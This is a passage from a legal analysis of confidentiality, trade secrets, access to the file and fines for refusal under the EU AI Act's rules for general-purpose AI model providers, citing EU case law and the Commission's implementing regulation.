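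Information that is not a trade secret may still be protected. Margoni and King want "confidential business information" in Article 78 to mean the same as "trade secrets", so that providers cannot use the vaguer phrase to hide more. This is sensible policy, but Article 339 protects a wider category. In *Bank Austria* (2006), the General Court held that professional secrecy covers information known to only a few people if its disclosure could cause serious harm and the interests at stake objectively deserve protection. A description of how a company guards its servers could meet these conditions even if it is not a trade secret.

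Protection can also weaken as information ages. In *Evonik Degussa* (2017), a dispute over publishing details of a chemicals cartel, the Court of Justice accepted that information at least five years old has normally lost its secrecy, unless the company shows that it is still essential to its commercial position. Few model weights will be worth much after five years, but a training method that the company still uses might be.

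### The exception for disclosure in the public interest

Article 78 does not protect trade secrets "in the cases referred to in Article 5" of the Directive. Article 5 lists situations in which a court must dismiss a trade secret owner's claim, including when someone was exercising freedom of expression, exposing wrongdoing to protect the general public interest, or protecting a legally recognised legitimate interest. Article 5 also covers workers who tell their representatives a trade secret that the representatives need to know.

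Lawmakers wrote this list for people whom companies sue, such as journalists and former employees. Its effect on a public authority is less clear. If an AI Office official found that a provider had concealed a dangerous test result and gave that result to a newspaper, Article 78 might not forbid the disclosure. But Article 339 contains no such exception, and the Staff Regulations direct officials to report wrongdoing through official channels, so the exception gives an individual official little freedom to leak.

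The Commission as an institution may be able to justify revealing part of a secret by arguing that it was protecting a legitimate interest, for example if it had to warn hospitals about a dangerous fault in a model. Article 78(4) supports this, since the duty of confidentiality does not affect the Commission's rights and obligations to issue warnings. In most cases, though, the Commission could warn people what a model does without revealing how the developer trained it.

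### Whether secrecy lets a provider refuse

Article 78 restricts what the recipient may do with information. It gives a provider no right to withhold that information from the Commission.

The wording supports this reading. Authorities must respect the confidentiality of information "obtained" in their work, so the duty begins once they have it. In the text the European Commission publishes, Article 53(7) applies Article 78 to documentation obtained from providers, "including trade secrets". That phrase would make no sense if providers could leave their trade secrets out. The Commission may demand source code under Article 92 and must protect it under Article 78, so lawmakers clearly expected the Commission to hold it.

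The Trade Secrets Directive does not give a provider grounds to withhold trade secrets from the Office either. Article 1(2)(b) leaves intact any EU rule that requires companies to disclose trade secrets to public authorities so that those authorities can do their work. Article 3(2) makes disclosure lawful where EU law requires it. A provider could therefore give its training methods to the Office, and the Office could read them, without violating the Directive.

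Where lawmakers wanted secrecy to limit a duty to share, they said so in the law. Article 53(1)(b) of the AI Act requires a model provider to inform companies that build on its model, but "without prejudice to" the need to protect trade secrets. The Data Act, the EU's law on data from connected products, lets a company refuse to share data in exceptional cases if it can show that sharing is highly likely to cause it serious economic damage. Articles 91 and 92 of the AI Act contain neither kind of limit.

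A provider can still object that a demand is disproportionate, and the more valuable the secret, the stronger the Commission's justification must be. For example, a provider might avoid handing over its complete training code by showing that two files would answer the question, but it could not withhold those two files on the grounds that they are secret. A promise of confidentiality to someone else, such as a publisher that licensed its archive to the provider, would not justify a refusal either, because a private contract cannot override an EU regulation.

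In voluntary testing, a company can insist on control over what outside evaluators publish because it can refuse them access. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control of this kind, out of concern for their trade secrets. Under Article 92, a company cannot refuse access, and the Commission sets the conditions in its decision. The limits on publication then come from Articles 78 and 339.

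### The dispute over who decides

In *Secrecy Without Oversight*, published on the Oxford Business Law Blog in July 2025, Gauci argued that Article 78 lets companies use secrecy claims to obstruct regulators. In his account, authorities may obtain disclosure only where it is strictly necessary, and a company can often delay them just by asserting confidentiality. Regulators must then go to court to see the material. He also criticised the Act for not distinguishing public disclosure from confidential disclosure to an authority, and for providing neither secure rooms nor a procedure for resolving disputes.

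Part of this argument rests on a misreading. Gauci quotes Article 78 as requiring that confidentiality "must not prevent or hinder effective enforcement", but these words are not in the article. It contains a duty to protect confidentiality in a way that also protects "the effective implementation of this Regulation". The words "strictly necessary" limit what authorities may request but do not let a company decide whether a request passes the test. The article also makes the distinction he misses, since all of it is about confidential material that authorities already hold.

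Gauci's argument is stronger as a prediction of how companies will behave. A company that wants to delay can dispute the necessity of each request, redact documents and wait for the Office to object. Larger developers did hesitate to share information during the first year, although the Commission could not compel them to at that time. Gauci was also writing mainly about AI systems and the national authorities that supervise them, many of which have fewer specialists than the AI Office.

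The European Commission adopted the implementing regulation a year after Gauci's article, and it includes some of what he wanted. In proceedings that could lead to a fine, the Commission can set a deadline for a company to justify each confidentiality claim and supply a redacted version. If the company does not comply, the Commission may treat the information as not confidential. Gauci had proposed a fixed limit of 30 days, but the regulation lets the Commission decide the length. The regulation does not create the secure facilities he suggested.

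Margoni and King reach nearly the opposite conclusion about the existing law. They call confidentiality under the AI Act "reactive", meaning that it restricts what authorities may pass on but does not remove the provider's original duty to disclose. They also argue that an authority, not the owner, must decide whether a claim of secrecy is justified.

In *CK v Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone company refused a contract to an Austrian identified as CK after an automated credit check. CK asked the credit agency how it had calculated the score, and the agency invoked trade secrecy. The Court of Justice held that an agency in this position must give the allegedly secret information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the individual may see. National law may not give trade secrets automatic priority.

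Margoni and King find the same approach in *Antea Polska* (2022), a case about public contracts. A public body must check a bidder's claim that its documents are secret and, as far as possible, release their essential content in a neutral form.

Neither judgment concerned the AI Act, and Margoni and King write mostly about the public summary of training content, where the difficult question is how much the public may learn. The Commission's access raises an easier question. In *CK* the Court treated disclosure to an authority as the way to protect a secret while resolving the dispute, so it would be odd to use the same secret as a reason to deny the authority access.

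One step in their argument is less secure, because they describe Article 5 of the Directive as covering disclosure "required by Union law", but that rule is in Article 3(2), to which Article 78 does not refer. This makes little difference to the Commission's access, since Articles 91 and 92 themselves impose the duty to disclose. It matters more when the Commission wants to pass a secret on, because it must then rely on one of the cases in Article 5 or another legal basis.

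A data protection authority, like the one in *CK*, can decide between a company and an individual without having any use for the secret itself. The AI Office, however, investigates the provider and may want to rely on the document it is judging. Letting the authority decide stops the provider from judging its own case, but it puts the Commission in nearly the same position. The implementing regulation partly corrects this. Before the Commission discloses information that a company claims is confidential, it must give the company a week to object. If the company objects, the Commission must issue a reasoned decision and wait at least another week, during which the company can ask the General Court to intervene. CCIA Europe considered a week too short for a large number of documents.

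This procedure applies only to material for proceedings that the Commission has formally opened. Until it opens them, a provider replying to the information requests of August 2026 can mark every page confidential without having to justify doing so. The Office can still read the reply, but the marking may prevent everyone else from learning anything from it, and Gauci's worry about excessive secrecy is justified on that point.

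### Attacks on the Commission's own systems

The Commission can keep business secrets confidential only if it stores them securely. CCIA Europe complained that the draft regulation disregarded the cybersecurity duty in Article 78(2), and asked for a strong provision modelled on Article 32 of the General Data Protection Regulation, which includes encryption and regular security testing. The final regulation still has no rule on how the Commission itself should store what it receives. The Commission is bound anyway by Article 78(2) and by a 2023 regulation on the cybersecurity of EU institutions, but neither specifies where a provider's files will be kept or who can open them.

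The Commission disclosed three attacks on its systems in 2026. On 30 January it found traces of an attack on the system that manages its staff's mobile devices. According to the Commission's *Commission responds to cyber attack on its central mobile infrastructure*, the attackers may have obtained the names and mobile numbers of some staff. The Commission contained the incident within nine hours and found no sign that the attackers had compromised the devices themselves.

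The March attack was much larger. CERT-EU's *European Commission cloud breach* (2026), a report by the EU institutions' cybersecurity service, describes how attackers tampered with Trivy, a security tool the Commission used. The Commission received the altered version through a normal software update. On 19 March the attackers used it to obtain a key to one of the Commission's cloud accounts at Amazon, and the first alerts came five days later. The attackers took about 92 gigabytes of compressed data from the service that hosts the Commission's public websites, and a criminal group published it on 28 March. The data included names, email addresses and some messages. The key also gave control over other Commission accounts, although CERT-EU found no indication that the attackers had moved into them. The Commission said its internal systems were unaffected.

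The third attack came after the AI Office had sent its first formal requests. *European Commission confirms cyberattack, says hackers used AI tool* (Martin, 2026) reports that the Commission detected the attack on 22 October and confirmed it publicly on 19 November, after Politico had reported it. The attack reportedly disrupted personnel systems, including payroll, for more than ten days. Politico reported that the attackers had used ARTEX, a freely available program that uses commercial AI models to find and exploit weaknesses. The FBI has warned that some attackers using ARTEX gained privileged access less than three hours after first targeting a victim.

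On 23 November the Commission warned users of its EU Academy training website that attackers had taken personal data. ABC News' *European Commission warns EU Academy users of data leak after AI-driven cyberattack* (2026) quotes a spokesman who would not confirm that the month-long campaign was under control.

None of these accounts mentions AI Office files. The March attack hit public websites, which an organisation should keep separate from confidential investigations, so it is weak evidence about how the Office protects secrets. The October attack is more worrying because it reached internal administrative systems, and the Commission may already have held developers' descriptions of how they protect their weights at the time. The Commission's investigation was still open in late November.

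The risk to business secrets depends on what the Commission holds. An intruder can copy a written reply in seconds, and even a careful institution will sometimes lose documents. The Office can lower the risk by testing models on the developer's servers and by reading the most sensitive documents in a data room, as the Commission did with Facebook's personal files. It could also store the few files it needs on computers without an internet connection.

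Article 78 does not require the Commission to tell a provider that somebody has stolen its secrets, but EU law requires institutions to report significant incidents to CERT-EU and serious personal data breaches to the people affected. A developer whose security plan leaked would need to know within hours so that it could change its defences. The implementing regulation does not prevent the Commission from promising such a warning in the terms of each request.

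### Compensation for a leak

Under Article 340 of the Treaty, the EU must compensate for damage that its institutions or staff cause in their work. The leading case on confidentiality is *Adams v Commission* (1985). In 1973 Stanley Adams, an employee of the Swiss drug company Hoffmann-La Roche, gave the Commission documents about the company's anticompetitive vitamin contracts. The Commission later gave the company copies of some of the documents, which it used to identify him. Swiss police arrested Adams, and his wife killed herself while he was in custody. A Swiss court then convicted him of economic espionage.

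The Court of Justice held that the Commission had to compensate Adams. The Commission had accepted his documents on the condition that it protect his identity, and it failed to warn him after learning that Roche was considering a criminal complaint. But the Court halved the compensation because Adams had not told the Commission that the documents could identify him, and had returned to Switzerland despite the danger.

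*Adams* confirms that the Commission can be liable for damages if it breaches its duty of secrecy, and that it may have to warn people when it learns of a threat to them. An AI developer would find it harder to win damages after a cyberattack. It would need to show a sufficiently serious breach of a rule that protects it, real damage, and a direct link between the two. Article 78(2) requires security to be effective but not perfect, so a successful attack would not prove a breach. The developer would also have to quantify its loss, which is difficult when the stolen secret is a training method that a rival may be using in secret.

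Proving the source of a leak may be harder still, because the provider's staff, its cloud company and other regulators may all have had the same document. In *Kočner* (2024), the Court of Justice awarded a Slovak businessman €2,000 after private messages from his phones reached the press. He did not have to prove whether the leak came from Slovakia or from Europol, the EU's police agency, because Europol's founding regulation makes both liable. The AI Act has no such rule. The provider might also lack evidence against the Commission if the Commission had ordered it to disable its logs during an evaluation.

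A provider can also sue an expert or a rival that misuses its secret. The Trade Secrets Directive lets courts order the defendant to stop using the secret and to pay damages. An injunction may be worth more to the provider than compensation from the EU if a European court can enforce it against the rival.

### Requests from the public

A lawful request for documents can also reveal a business secret. Regulation 1049/2001 lets any EU citizen or resident ask for documents the Commission holds, including those it received from companies. A journalist could ask for the Office's letters of August 2026 and the developers' replies.

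The Commission must refuse access to a document if disclosure would undermine commercial interests or the purpose of an investigation, unless an overriding public interest justifies disclosure. It must also refuse if disclosure would undermine public security, regardless of any public interest in disclosure. The public security exception would probably cover a description of how a developer protects its model weights. If only part of a document is sensitive, the Commission must release the rest. It must consult the company that supplied a document unless it is clear whether the document should be released.

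The courts let the Commission refuse access to the files of some kinds of investigation without examining each document. In *EnBW* (2014), an energy company wanted the file of a cartel case so that it could claim damages. The Court of Justice accepted a general presumption that disclosing the file would harm the companies' commercial interests and the investigation. It relied partly on competition law's narrower rules on who may see the file. The implementing regulation also has narrow rules on when an accused provider may see the file, so the Commission has a good argument for the same presumption once it opens proceedings. The argument is weaker for replies to routine information requests, which may never lead to proceedings.

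EU courts have already ruled on a request for documents about an AI system. In 2018 Patrick Breyer, a German politician, asked for documents on iBorderCtrl, an EU-funded project that tested a lie detector for travellers. In 2023 the Court of Justice upheld a ruling that granted him only partial access. The developers' commercial interest in their technology prevailed, although the project raised ethical questions.

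In *PTC Therapeutics* (2020), however, the Court of Justice refused to presume that a clinical trial report was confidential. A drug company had tried to stop the European Medicines Agency from releasing the report, and the Court held that the company had to explain specifically how releasing each passage would harm it. Safety tests of an AI model are more like clinical trials than like a cartel file, because the tests and trials both inform a judgment about whether a product is safe to sell. A provider that wants to keep such tests secret would be wise to prepare detailed reasons for each passage in advance.

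If the Commission decides to release a document over the provider's objection, the provider can ask the General Court to suspend the decision. Judges have granted suspensions in such cases because publication cannot be undone. In *Pilkington* (2013), a glass maker obtained a suspension that stopped the Commission from publishing some details about its customers and products while the court considered its case.

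## Disclosing secret evidence during proceedings

A provider accused of breaking the AI Act needs to see the evidence to respond, but some of that evidence may be another company's secret. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights gives everyone the right to see their own file but also protects business secrets. In *Hoffmann-La Roche* (1979), the Court of Justice held that the Commission may not use a document against a company if withholding it harms the company's defence. The Commission must therefore disclose such a document in some form or do without it.

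Competitors' secrets can easily end up in an AI Act case file. The European Commission can demand information only from providers, but a provider's closest rivals are usually providers too. A firm that builds on the accused provider's model may also file a complaint and attach its contract. Under the Commission's implementing regulation, anyone who volunteers a document for the proceedings agrees that the accused provider may see it under the rules on access to the file.

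### What the provider sees, and when

A provider has no access to the Commission's file until it receives the preliminary findings, which set out the case against it in writing. It may therefore have to answer questions for months without knowing what a rival has told the Commission. The delay stops providers from fitting their answers to the evidence.

Once the provider has the findings, it can request access to the Commission's file. The provider itself receives every document that the findings mention, with business secrets redacted. A limited number of its outside lawyers, economists and technical experts may read the whole file without redactions, including documents that the Commission collected but did not use. Lawyers call such a group a confidentiality ring, although the regulation refers only to "terms of disclosure", which the Commission sets in a decision.

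The provider must give the Commission the names of the confidentiality ring's members in advance. Members may not be the provider's employees. They may not tell anyone outside the ring what they have read, and may use the information only for the case and related litigation under the AI Act. The Commission decides whether they read the documents electronically or at its offices.

Technical experts are particularly important in AI cases because a lawyer cannot judge a test log or a server configuration. But the provider's engineers, who know the model best, cannot join the ring. The field is small, so an outside expert may also have advised other developers. The regulation does not require the Commission to tell a document's owner who will read it, which makes it hard for the owner to warn the Commission about such ties.

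If a ring member takes a job with the accused provider, or with another company active on the same markets, during the investigation or in the following three years, both the member and the provider must promptly inform the Commission of the terms. The member must also give assurances that they no longer have access to the secret documents and will keep the contents confidential. These requirements don't prohibit the move, so a security expert who has read about a rival's defences could join the provider's security team a week after the case ends.

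In exceptional circumstances, the Commission can withhold all or part of a document even from the ring. It must find that the likely harm to the company that submitted the document outweighs the document's importance for the right to be heard. A list of unrepaired weaknesses in a rival's servers might qualify if the case against the provider barely depends on it. If the Commission wrongly withholds an incriminating document from the accused company, the courts disregard that document under *Aalborg Portland* (2004), a cement cartel case. They can also annul the decision if a withheld document could have helped the defence.

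The ring is not guaranteed either. The Commission may give access to redacted documents instead, if this avoids a disproportionate delay or administrative burden.

Providers have no right of access to internal documents of the Commission, the AI Board and the scientific panel, but the Commission may still disclose and use whatever it needs to prove an infringement. This could cause disputes over the Office's own tests, because the Office may want to keep its questions from the provider, but a provider accused on the basis of a test must be able to check whether the test was fair. In competition cases, companies can see the results, terms of reference and methodology of studies commissioned by the Commission, under a Commission notice of 2005. For AI tests, the Commission could show the questions to the technical experts in the confidentiality ring but not to the provider.

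### How the Commission tests a claim of secrecy

In competition proceedings, the burden of proof falls on whoever asks for confidential treatment, according to an opinion from the EU's data protection supervisor, EDPS (2025). The implementing regulation puts a similar burden on the owner of a document in an AI case. The Commission may require the owner to identify the passages it considers secret and the people or companies in relation to whom they are secret. It may also set a deadline for the owner to provide:

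- a justification for each document or passage;
- a version with clear and intelligible redactions;
- a short description of each redaction that does not reveal the secret.

The descriptions help the accused provider decide what to ask for. A provider that sees "number of staff with access to the weights" instead of a black bar can judge whether the missing information could matter to its defence.

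If the owner does not comply, the Commission "may consider" that the information is not confidential. This default works well against a company that marks 400 pages as secret and justifies none of them. It is not automatic, and the Commission should use it carefully. For example, if a company's lawyer filed a day late, a court might well find it disproportionate to give a competitor the plan of the company's servers.

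The Commission may disclose information even if its owner has justified a claim of confidentiality, either because the information is not secret or because there is an overriding interest in disclosing it. The owner has one week to object. If the Commission then decides to disclose the information, it must give reasons and set a disclosure date at least another week away.

That second week protects the owner's right to go to court before disclosure, which the Court of Justice recognised in *AKZO Chemie* (1986). A small British company had complained to the Commission about AKZO, a chemical company. The Commission gave the complainant documents from AKZO before AKZO could challenge the decision to disclose them, and the Court annulled that decision.

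An accused provider that wants to see more of the file has a weaker remedy than the owner of a secret, who can go to court immediately. In *Cimenteries CBR* (1992), the EU's lower court held that a company cannot challenge a refusal of access to the file until the Commission has adopted its final decision, so the provider may have to wait until after it is fined.

### A rival's security report

Suppose thieves copy the model weights of a developer, Alder, and the Commission accuses Alder of poor security. During the proceedings, the Commission obtains a security report from Alder's rival, Birch, to show what other companies do. According to one page, two employees must approve every copy of Birch's weights, an alarm goes off when a file transfer exceeds a certain size, and somebody tried to steal the weights last March. Birch marks the whole page as secret.

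The Commission gives Birch ten days to justify its claim for each passage. Birch replies that the approval rule is part of its defences, that thieves could use the size limit to avoid the alarm, and that news of the attempted theft would drive away customers. It also sends a redacted page with descriptions such as "threshold for an automatic alarm".

The Commission accepts the claim about the alarm. It rejects the claim about the approval rule because Birch has already described the rule on its website. It agrees that the attempted theft is secret, but sees an overriding interest in disclosing it because the Commission will use it in the preliminary findings to argue that Alder should have expected an attack. The Commission tells Birch that it will disclose the approval rule and the attempted theft unless Birch objects within a week.

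Birch objects only to the disclosure of the attempted theft. The Commission adopts a reasoned decision to disclose it eight days after notifying Birch. Birch can ask the General Court to suspend that decision, as the glass maker did in *Pilkington*. If it doesn't, Alder's managers could learn of the attempted theft with the preliminary findings, but they still wouldn't learn the alarm's size limit.

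The members of Alder's confidentiality ring can read the whole page. Their technical expert notices that Birch's alarm would have missed the theft from Alder because the size limit is too high. The expert can tell the Commission this, but cannot tell Alder.

Within a week of receiving access, the ring's members can ask the Commission for a version of the page that Alder may read, or for permission to admit another outside adviser. The Commission may agree only in exceptional cases, where this is indispensable for Alder's right to be heard. It must first ask Birch to consent, for example to a sentence stating that its alarm would not have detected a transfer of that size. If Birch refuses, the Commission sets the terms itself.

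### Rings in competition and digital-markets cases

In competition cases, the right of access to the file does not cover business secrets, according to European Commission guidance. Officials and companies negotiate redacted versions of the documents, a process PYMNTS calls "often arduous". The European Commission's *Data rooms and confidentiality rings* describes confidentiality rings as a form of negotiated disclosure and data rooms as "an exceptional tool". According to Mondaq's *DG Competition publishes best practices on disclosure of information in data rooms*, outside advisers who read documents in a data room may not take away copies or notes, and their client receives only a report that officials have checked for secrets.

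The AI rules closely follow those for the Digital Markets Act, the EU's law on the largest digital platforms. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2023/814* (2023) also gives the accused company redacted documents and gives its outside advisers the full file. Linklaters' *DMA Insight 6* called this procedure "brand new". Under both laws, the European Commission can impose a confidentiality ring without the consent of the companies that own the secrets. The law firm Paul, Weiss (2025) reported that the Commission was also considering wider use of rings in competition cases.

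The European Commission's *Case DMA.100109* (2025), which fined Apple €500 million over its App Store rules, describes one such confidentiality ring. The Commission adopted its preliminary findings on 24 June 2024 and gave Apple's outside lawyers the redacted documents the next day. From 26 June to 11 July, the lawyers could read the full file in a data room at the Commission's premises. Apple received their report after the Commission had approved it, and replied to the findings on 29 July. An AI provider may have only 21 days to reply, so a data room lasting as long as Apple's would use up most of that time.

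Two weeks after the data room closed, the Commission wrote to Apple about possible breaches of its rules, concerned that information had reached people who were not yet entitled to it. The letter shows how much a ring depends on the discipline of its members, though it does not prove that there was a leak.

Apple also complained about the file, including the minutes of the Commission's meetings with third parties. The Commission did not finalise the minutes of a November 2022 meeting until 2 July 2024, while the data room was open. The Commission replied that it had relied on notes taken at the time and had not used the minutes as evidence against Apple. The AI Office could face similar complaints because it learns so much in informal talks, so it would be wise to finalise its minutes promptly.

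The European Commission's *Template pursuant to Section 3 (a) of the ICN Framework* (2026) explains that companies in competition cases can take certain procedural complaints to hearing officers. These officers are independent of the officials running the case. The AI regulation lacks this safeguard, so the Commission decides disputes over secrecy in cases it is also bringing.

| | Competition cases | Digital Markets Act | AI Act |
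|---|---|---|---|
| Basis of the ring | Agreement | Commission decision | Commission decision |
| Hearing officer | Yes | No | No |
| Opening of proceedings | Commission publishes the steps in each case | Commission must announce it | No duty to announce it |

### Industry's objections

CCIA Europe's *Consultation on detailed arrangements on GPAI model evaluations and proceedings* (2026) said the draft regulation gave overly broad access to the file and could expose source code and other sensitive trade secrets. The association wanted to limit access to those who need to know, and objected to the Commission's broad discretion over redactions. The final regulation keeps both the unredacted access and the Commission's discretion.

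The provider itself gets redacted documents, so it is less likely to receive a rival's source code than this suggests. People in the confidentiality ring could still see the code. A need-to-know rule would reduce that risk, but someone, probably the Commission, would have to decide in advance which documents the defence needs, and the Commission has little reason to look for weaknesses in its own case. The objection to the Commission's discretion is more convincing, especially without a hearing officer.

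The regulation probably does not allow the extensions to the one-week objection period that CCIA Europe wanted, because it provides for extending only time limits that the Commission sets. The Commission could achieve much the same result by notifying owners about a few documents at a time.

### What the public learns

Uuk had the opposite concern, that the public would learn too little. He asked the Commission to publish a summary of its findings after every evaluation, leaving out trade secrets but giving enough detail to inform the public. He also wanted researchers and civil society groups to be able to submit evidence during proceedings. The final regulation does not require the Commission to publish results, and it includes no formal procedure for such submissions. If the Office found a serious danger and the provider quietly fixed it, businesses using the model might never find out.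 The Commission can still choose to publish a summary, provided it protects trade secrets.

The Commission publishes all its decisions after checking them for confidential information, a spokesman told Tech Policy Press (*EU Decision Behind €120M Fine on Musk's X Released by US Lawmakers*). But an evaluation may never lead to a decision on a fine, and the check can take months. In December 2025, the Commission fined the social network X under the Digital Services Act. Its decision was marked "SENSITIVE" and for distribution only to people who needed to know. A committee of the US House of Representatives published the decision in January 2026 and said it had subpoenaed the document, according to MLex's *Reasons for EU's €120m fine on X published by US House Judiciary* (2026). The Commission published the decision months later, according to MLex's *X's EU digital services law fine decision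 published*.

An American AI provider or its lawyers could receive a similar subpoena for a rival's documents. The EU's restrictions on using those documents might not stop Congress from publishing them. The Commission could lower this risk by showing the most sensitive documents only at its own premises and forbidding copies.

Evidence is even harder for the public to obtain than decisions. *What the EU's X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced* (Fabbri, 2026) says the Commission presumes that evidence in Digital Services Act cases should stay undisclosed. Privacy International's *How New EU Access to Documents Rules Can Reduce Transparency* says that rules of December 2024 introduced a formal presumption of this kind for that law and the Digital Markets Act. It objects that no Court of Justice judgment had established the presumption for either law. The Commission may well want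 to treat AI Act files the same way.

### Protecting complainants

Uuk also warned that firms might be afraid to complain about a provider whose model their products depend on. The provider could retaliate by raising prices, offering worse access or ending the service. He wanted the regulation to treat a complainant's identity as confidential by default, and to require a reasoned decision before the Commission disclosed it. The final text has no such rule. It also lacks a provision, found in the procedure for the Digital Markets Act, that lets third parties have their names removed from comments they submit in certain consultations.

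The AI regulation can also protect complainants, because it covers "other confidential information" as well as business secrets. In *BPB Industries* (1995), a competition case about plasterboard, the Court of Justice accepted that the Commission could refuse to show a dominant supplier letters from its customers, because the supplier might retaliate against them. A firm that complains about an AI provider could ask for the same protection, but would have to justify it. Removing the firm's name may not be enough to hide its identity. For example, if only one hospital software company uses a model in a particular way, a complaint about that use identifies the company.

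## What happens when a provider refuses

The Commission cannot enter a provider's systems by force, but it can fine a provider that withholds documents or denies evaluators access to its model. It can also require the provider to change the model or withdraw it from the EU market.

### From refusal to decision

According to the European Commission's *Article 101* page, the Commission may fine a provider that has intentionally or negligently:

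- infringed the relevant provisions of the AI Act;
- failed to comply with an information request, or supplied incorrect, incomplete or misleading information;
- failed to comply with a measure requested under Article 93;
- failed to give the Commission access to a model for an evaluation.

A company that ignores a clear deadline will find it hard to deny that it was at least negligent. It might succeed if, for example, an unforeseeable failure at its cloud company cut off the evaluators' access.

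Under its implementing regulation, the European Commission may open proceedings that could lead to a fine, but it is not required to, and it has no deadline for finishing them. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that cases against OpenAI and Anthropic could open as early as December.

The Commission must then send the provider its preliminary findings. The provider has at least 21 days to reply in writing, and the Commission may ignore anything that arrives late. The Commission can extend this deadline, as it can for information requests. The March 2026 draft allowed only 14 days, according to PPC Land (2026). CCIA Europe had asked for at least four weeks, and up to two months in complex cases.

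The reply may be at most 50 pages long, with no more than 4,700 characters per page. Annexes do not count toward the limit if they contain only evidence and are proportionate in number and length. CCIA Europe wanted the Commission to be able to waive the limit in complex technical cases, but the final regulation does not provide for this. Fifty pages should be enough in a case about refusal, where the main facts are what the Commission demanded and what it received, but could be too few in a dispute about whether a model is dangerous. The regulation also does not provide for an oral hearing, which companies can request in competition cases.

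After considering the reply, the Commission either imposes a fine or closes the proceedings by a decision. If the case began with a complaint from a company that builds on the model, that company may comment before the Commission closes it. The Commission can reopen a closed case, for example if it relied on misleading information or if the model's systemic risks have changed significantly. CCIA Europe objected that this leaves providers in permanent uncertainty and wanted to limit reopening to cases with significant new evidence.

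### How large the fine can be

The maximum fine is 3% of the provider's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The maximum is therefore €15 million for every provider with a turnover below €500 million. For a provider with a turnover of €20 million, that is nine months' revenue. For a provider with a turnover of €300 billion, the maximum is €9 billion, and Christoph estimated that Alphabet, Google's parent company, could face a larger fine than that.

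Article 99 of the AI Act caps fines for small companies that supply AI systems at the lower of a percentage of their turnover and a fixed amount, and the Digital Omnibus extended this rule to somewhat larger firms. Article 101 has no such rule for model providers. However, the Commission must consider the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement and set a proportionate fine, so it would struggle to justify fining a small company nine months' revenue for one missing document. It must also consider any commitments the provider has made under the Code of Practice.

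The official text of Article 101 sets the same maximum fine for all four grounds, including refusing to provide information or access. Christoph gave a lower maximum for these refusals, 1% of turnover or €7.5 million. Those figures match the ones in Article 99 for giving authorities incorrect information about AI systems, which may explain the error.

If the maximum fine for refusal were 1% of turnover, a provider whose documents would expose it to a 3% fine might save money by withholding them. Refusal is less attractive when it carries the same maximum fine as the breach the documents would reveal. It may still save the provider money if the documents would also lead to lawsuits or to the model's withdrawal from the market.

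### A fine for refusal proves only the refusal

To fine a provider for refusing, the Commission must prove that it made a valid demand and that the provider intentionally or negligently failed to comply. It does not have to prove that the model is dangerous or that the provider broke any other rule, and a fine does not mean that either is true.

The Commission has previously penalised a company for giving misleading information without changing its decision in the case under review. In 2017 it fined Facebook €110 million for giving misleading information during the review of its purchase of WhatsApp. It left its approval in place because the misleading information had not affected the outcome.

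Unless the exemption for open-source models applies, Article 53 requires a provider to give its technical documentation to the AI Office on request. Withholding it therefore breaches one of the provider's main duties as well as the request itself. If the documentation doesn't exist, the provider has also breached its duty to write it. The Commission can't tell from silence alone whether the provider is withholding the documentation or never wrote it.

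A provider could face one fine for refusing and another for an underlying breach that the Commission proves from other evidence. Article 101 does not specify whether the 3% maximum applies to each infringement or to all of them together. In competition law, the courts apply the maximum to each infringement separately.

### What the Commission may infer from silence

A provider's refusal does not count as proof of the suspected breach under either the AI Act or the implementing regulation. The closest rule is that a secrecy claim fails by default if it is not proved, which affects only who may read the document.

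EU trade law goes further. When the Commission investigates whether foreign companies are selling goods in the EU at unfairly low prices, it may rely on the "facts available" if a company refuses to provide information or impedes the investigation. For example, if a foreign bicycle maker will not reveal the prices it charges in its home market, the Commission can use figures from the European manufacturers' complaint, which it should check against independent sources where practicable. The result may be less favourable to the company than if it had cooperated.

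Even under this rule, the law does not presume evasion just because a company refuses to cooperate, and the authorities still need a consistent body of evidence. The Court of Justice held this in *Maxcom* (2017), a dispute about whether Chinese bicycles were entering the EU through Indonesia to avoid duties.

The Commission would have trouble applying the trade rule to AI providers without new legislation. The rule exists partly because the Commission cannot compel foreign exporters to answer, whereas it can fine AI providers that refuse. Fines are also meant to punish, unlike anti-dumping duties, which are meant to correct prices, so the presumption of innocence makes it harder to fill gaps in the evidence with assumptions when imposing a fine.

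Under general EU law, the Commission can still draw some conclusions from a provider's silence. In *Aalborg Portland*, the cement cartel case, the Court of Justice held that one side's evidence may be strong enough to require an explanation from the other. If the other side gives none, the evidence may be enough to prove the point.

For example, suppose a provider reports that its public model cannot break into a well-defended network, but the model does so repeatedly when the Office tests it. If the provider refuses to release its test records, the Commission could reasonably conclude that the report was wrong. But if the Commission has only an anonymous tip, the refusal would justify a fine and further investigation, not a finding that the report was wrong. The Commission also could not count a refusal against the provider if the question demanded an admission that *Orkem* protects the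 provider from making.

Withholding information is riskier for a provider that has not signed the Code of Practice and does not follow a European standard. Articles 53 and 55 require such a provider to demonstrate that it complies by other adequate means. If it sends nothing, it fails to meet this requirement, and the Commission may not need to infer anything about the model to find a breach.

### Changes to a model and withdrawal from the market

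A fine may not make anyone safer, so the Commission can also require a provider to act. According to the European Commission's *Article 93* page, it may do so "where necessary and appropriate". The article uses the word "request", but a provider that does not comply can face a fine. The Commission may request:

- measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover documentation, copyright and the EU representative;
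- measures to reduce a systemic risk, if an evaluation under Article 92 has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" about it;
- restrictions on the model's availability, or its withdrawal or recall.

A provider that refuses access can make it harder for the Commission to require safety measures, because those measures depend on an evaluation. The Office could still evaluate the public version through an ordinary customer account, or download the model if its weights are public. But if the concern is an ability that only the unrestricted version displays, the refusal may prevent the evaluation that would justify the measures. The Commission cannot use the provision on compliance measures instead, because it omits Article 55, which contains the safety and security duties for models with systemic risk.

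Article 93 lets the Commission restrict or withdraw a model, the most severe measure, without an evaluation, even though a milder measure requires one. The Commission would still have to show that the measure was proportionate. Removing a model that thousands of businesses use would be very hard to justify if the provider had only sent a document late, but easier if there were strong signs of a serious danger and the provider had blocked every other way to investigate it.

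The Act defines withdrawal and recall for AI systems but not for models. Withdrawing a system stops further supply, while recalling it means taking back or disabling what customers already have. For a model that customers reach through an API, the provider can do both by ending the service in the EU. Neither works well for a model with published weights, because the provider cannot delete other people's copies.

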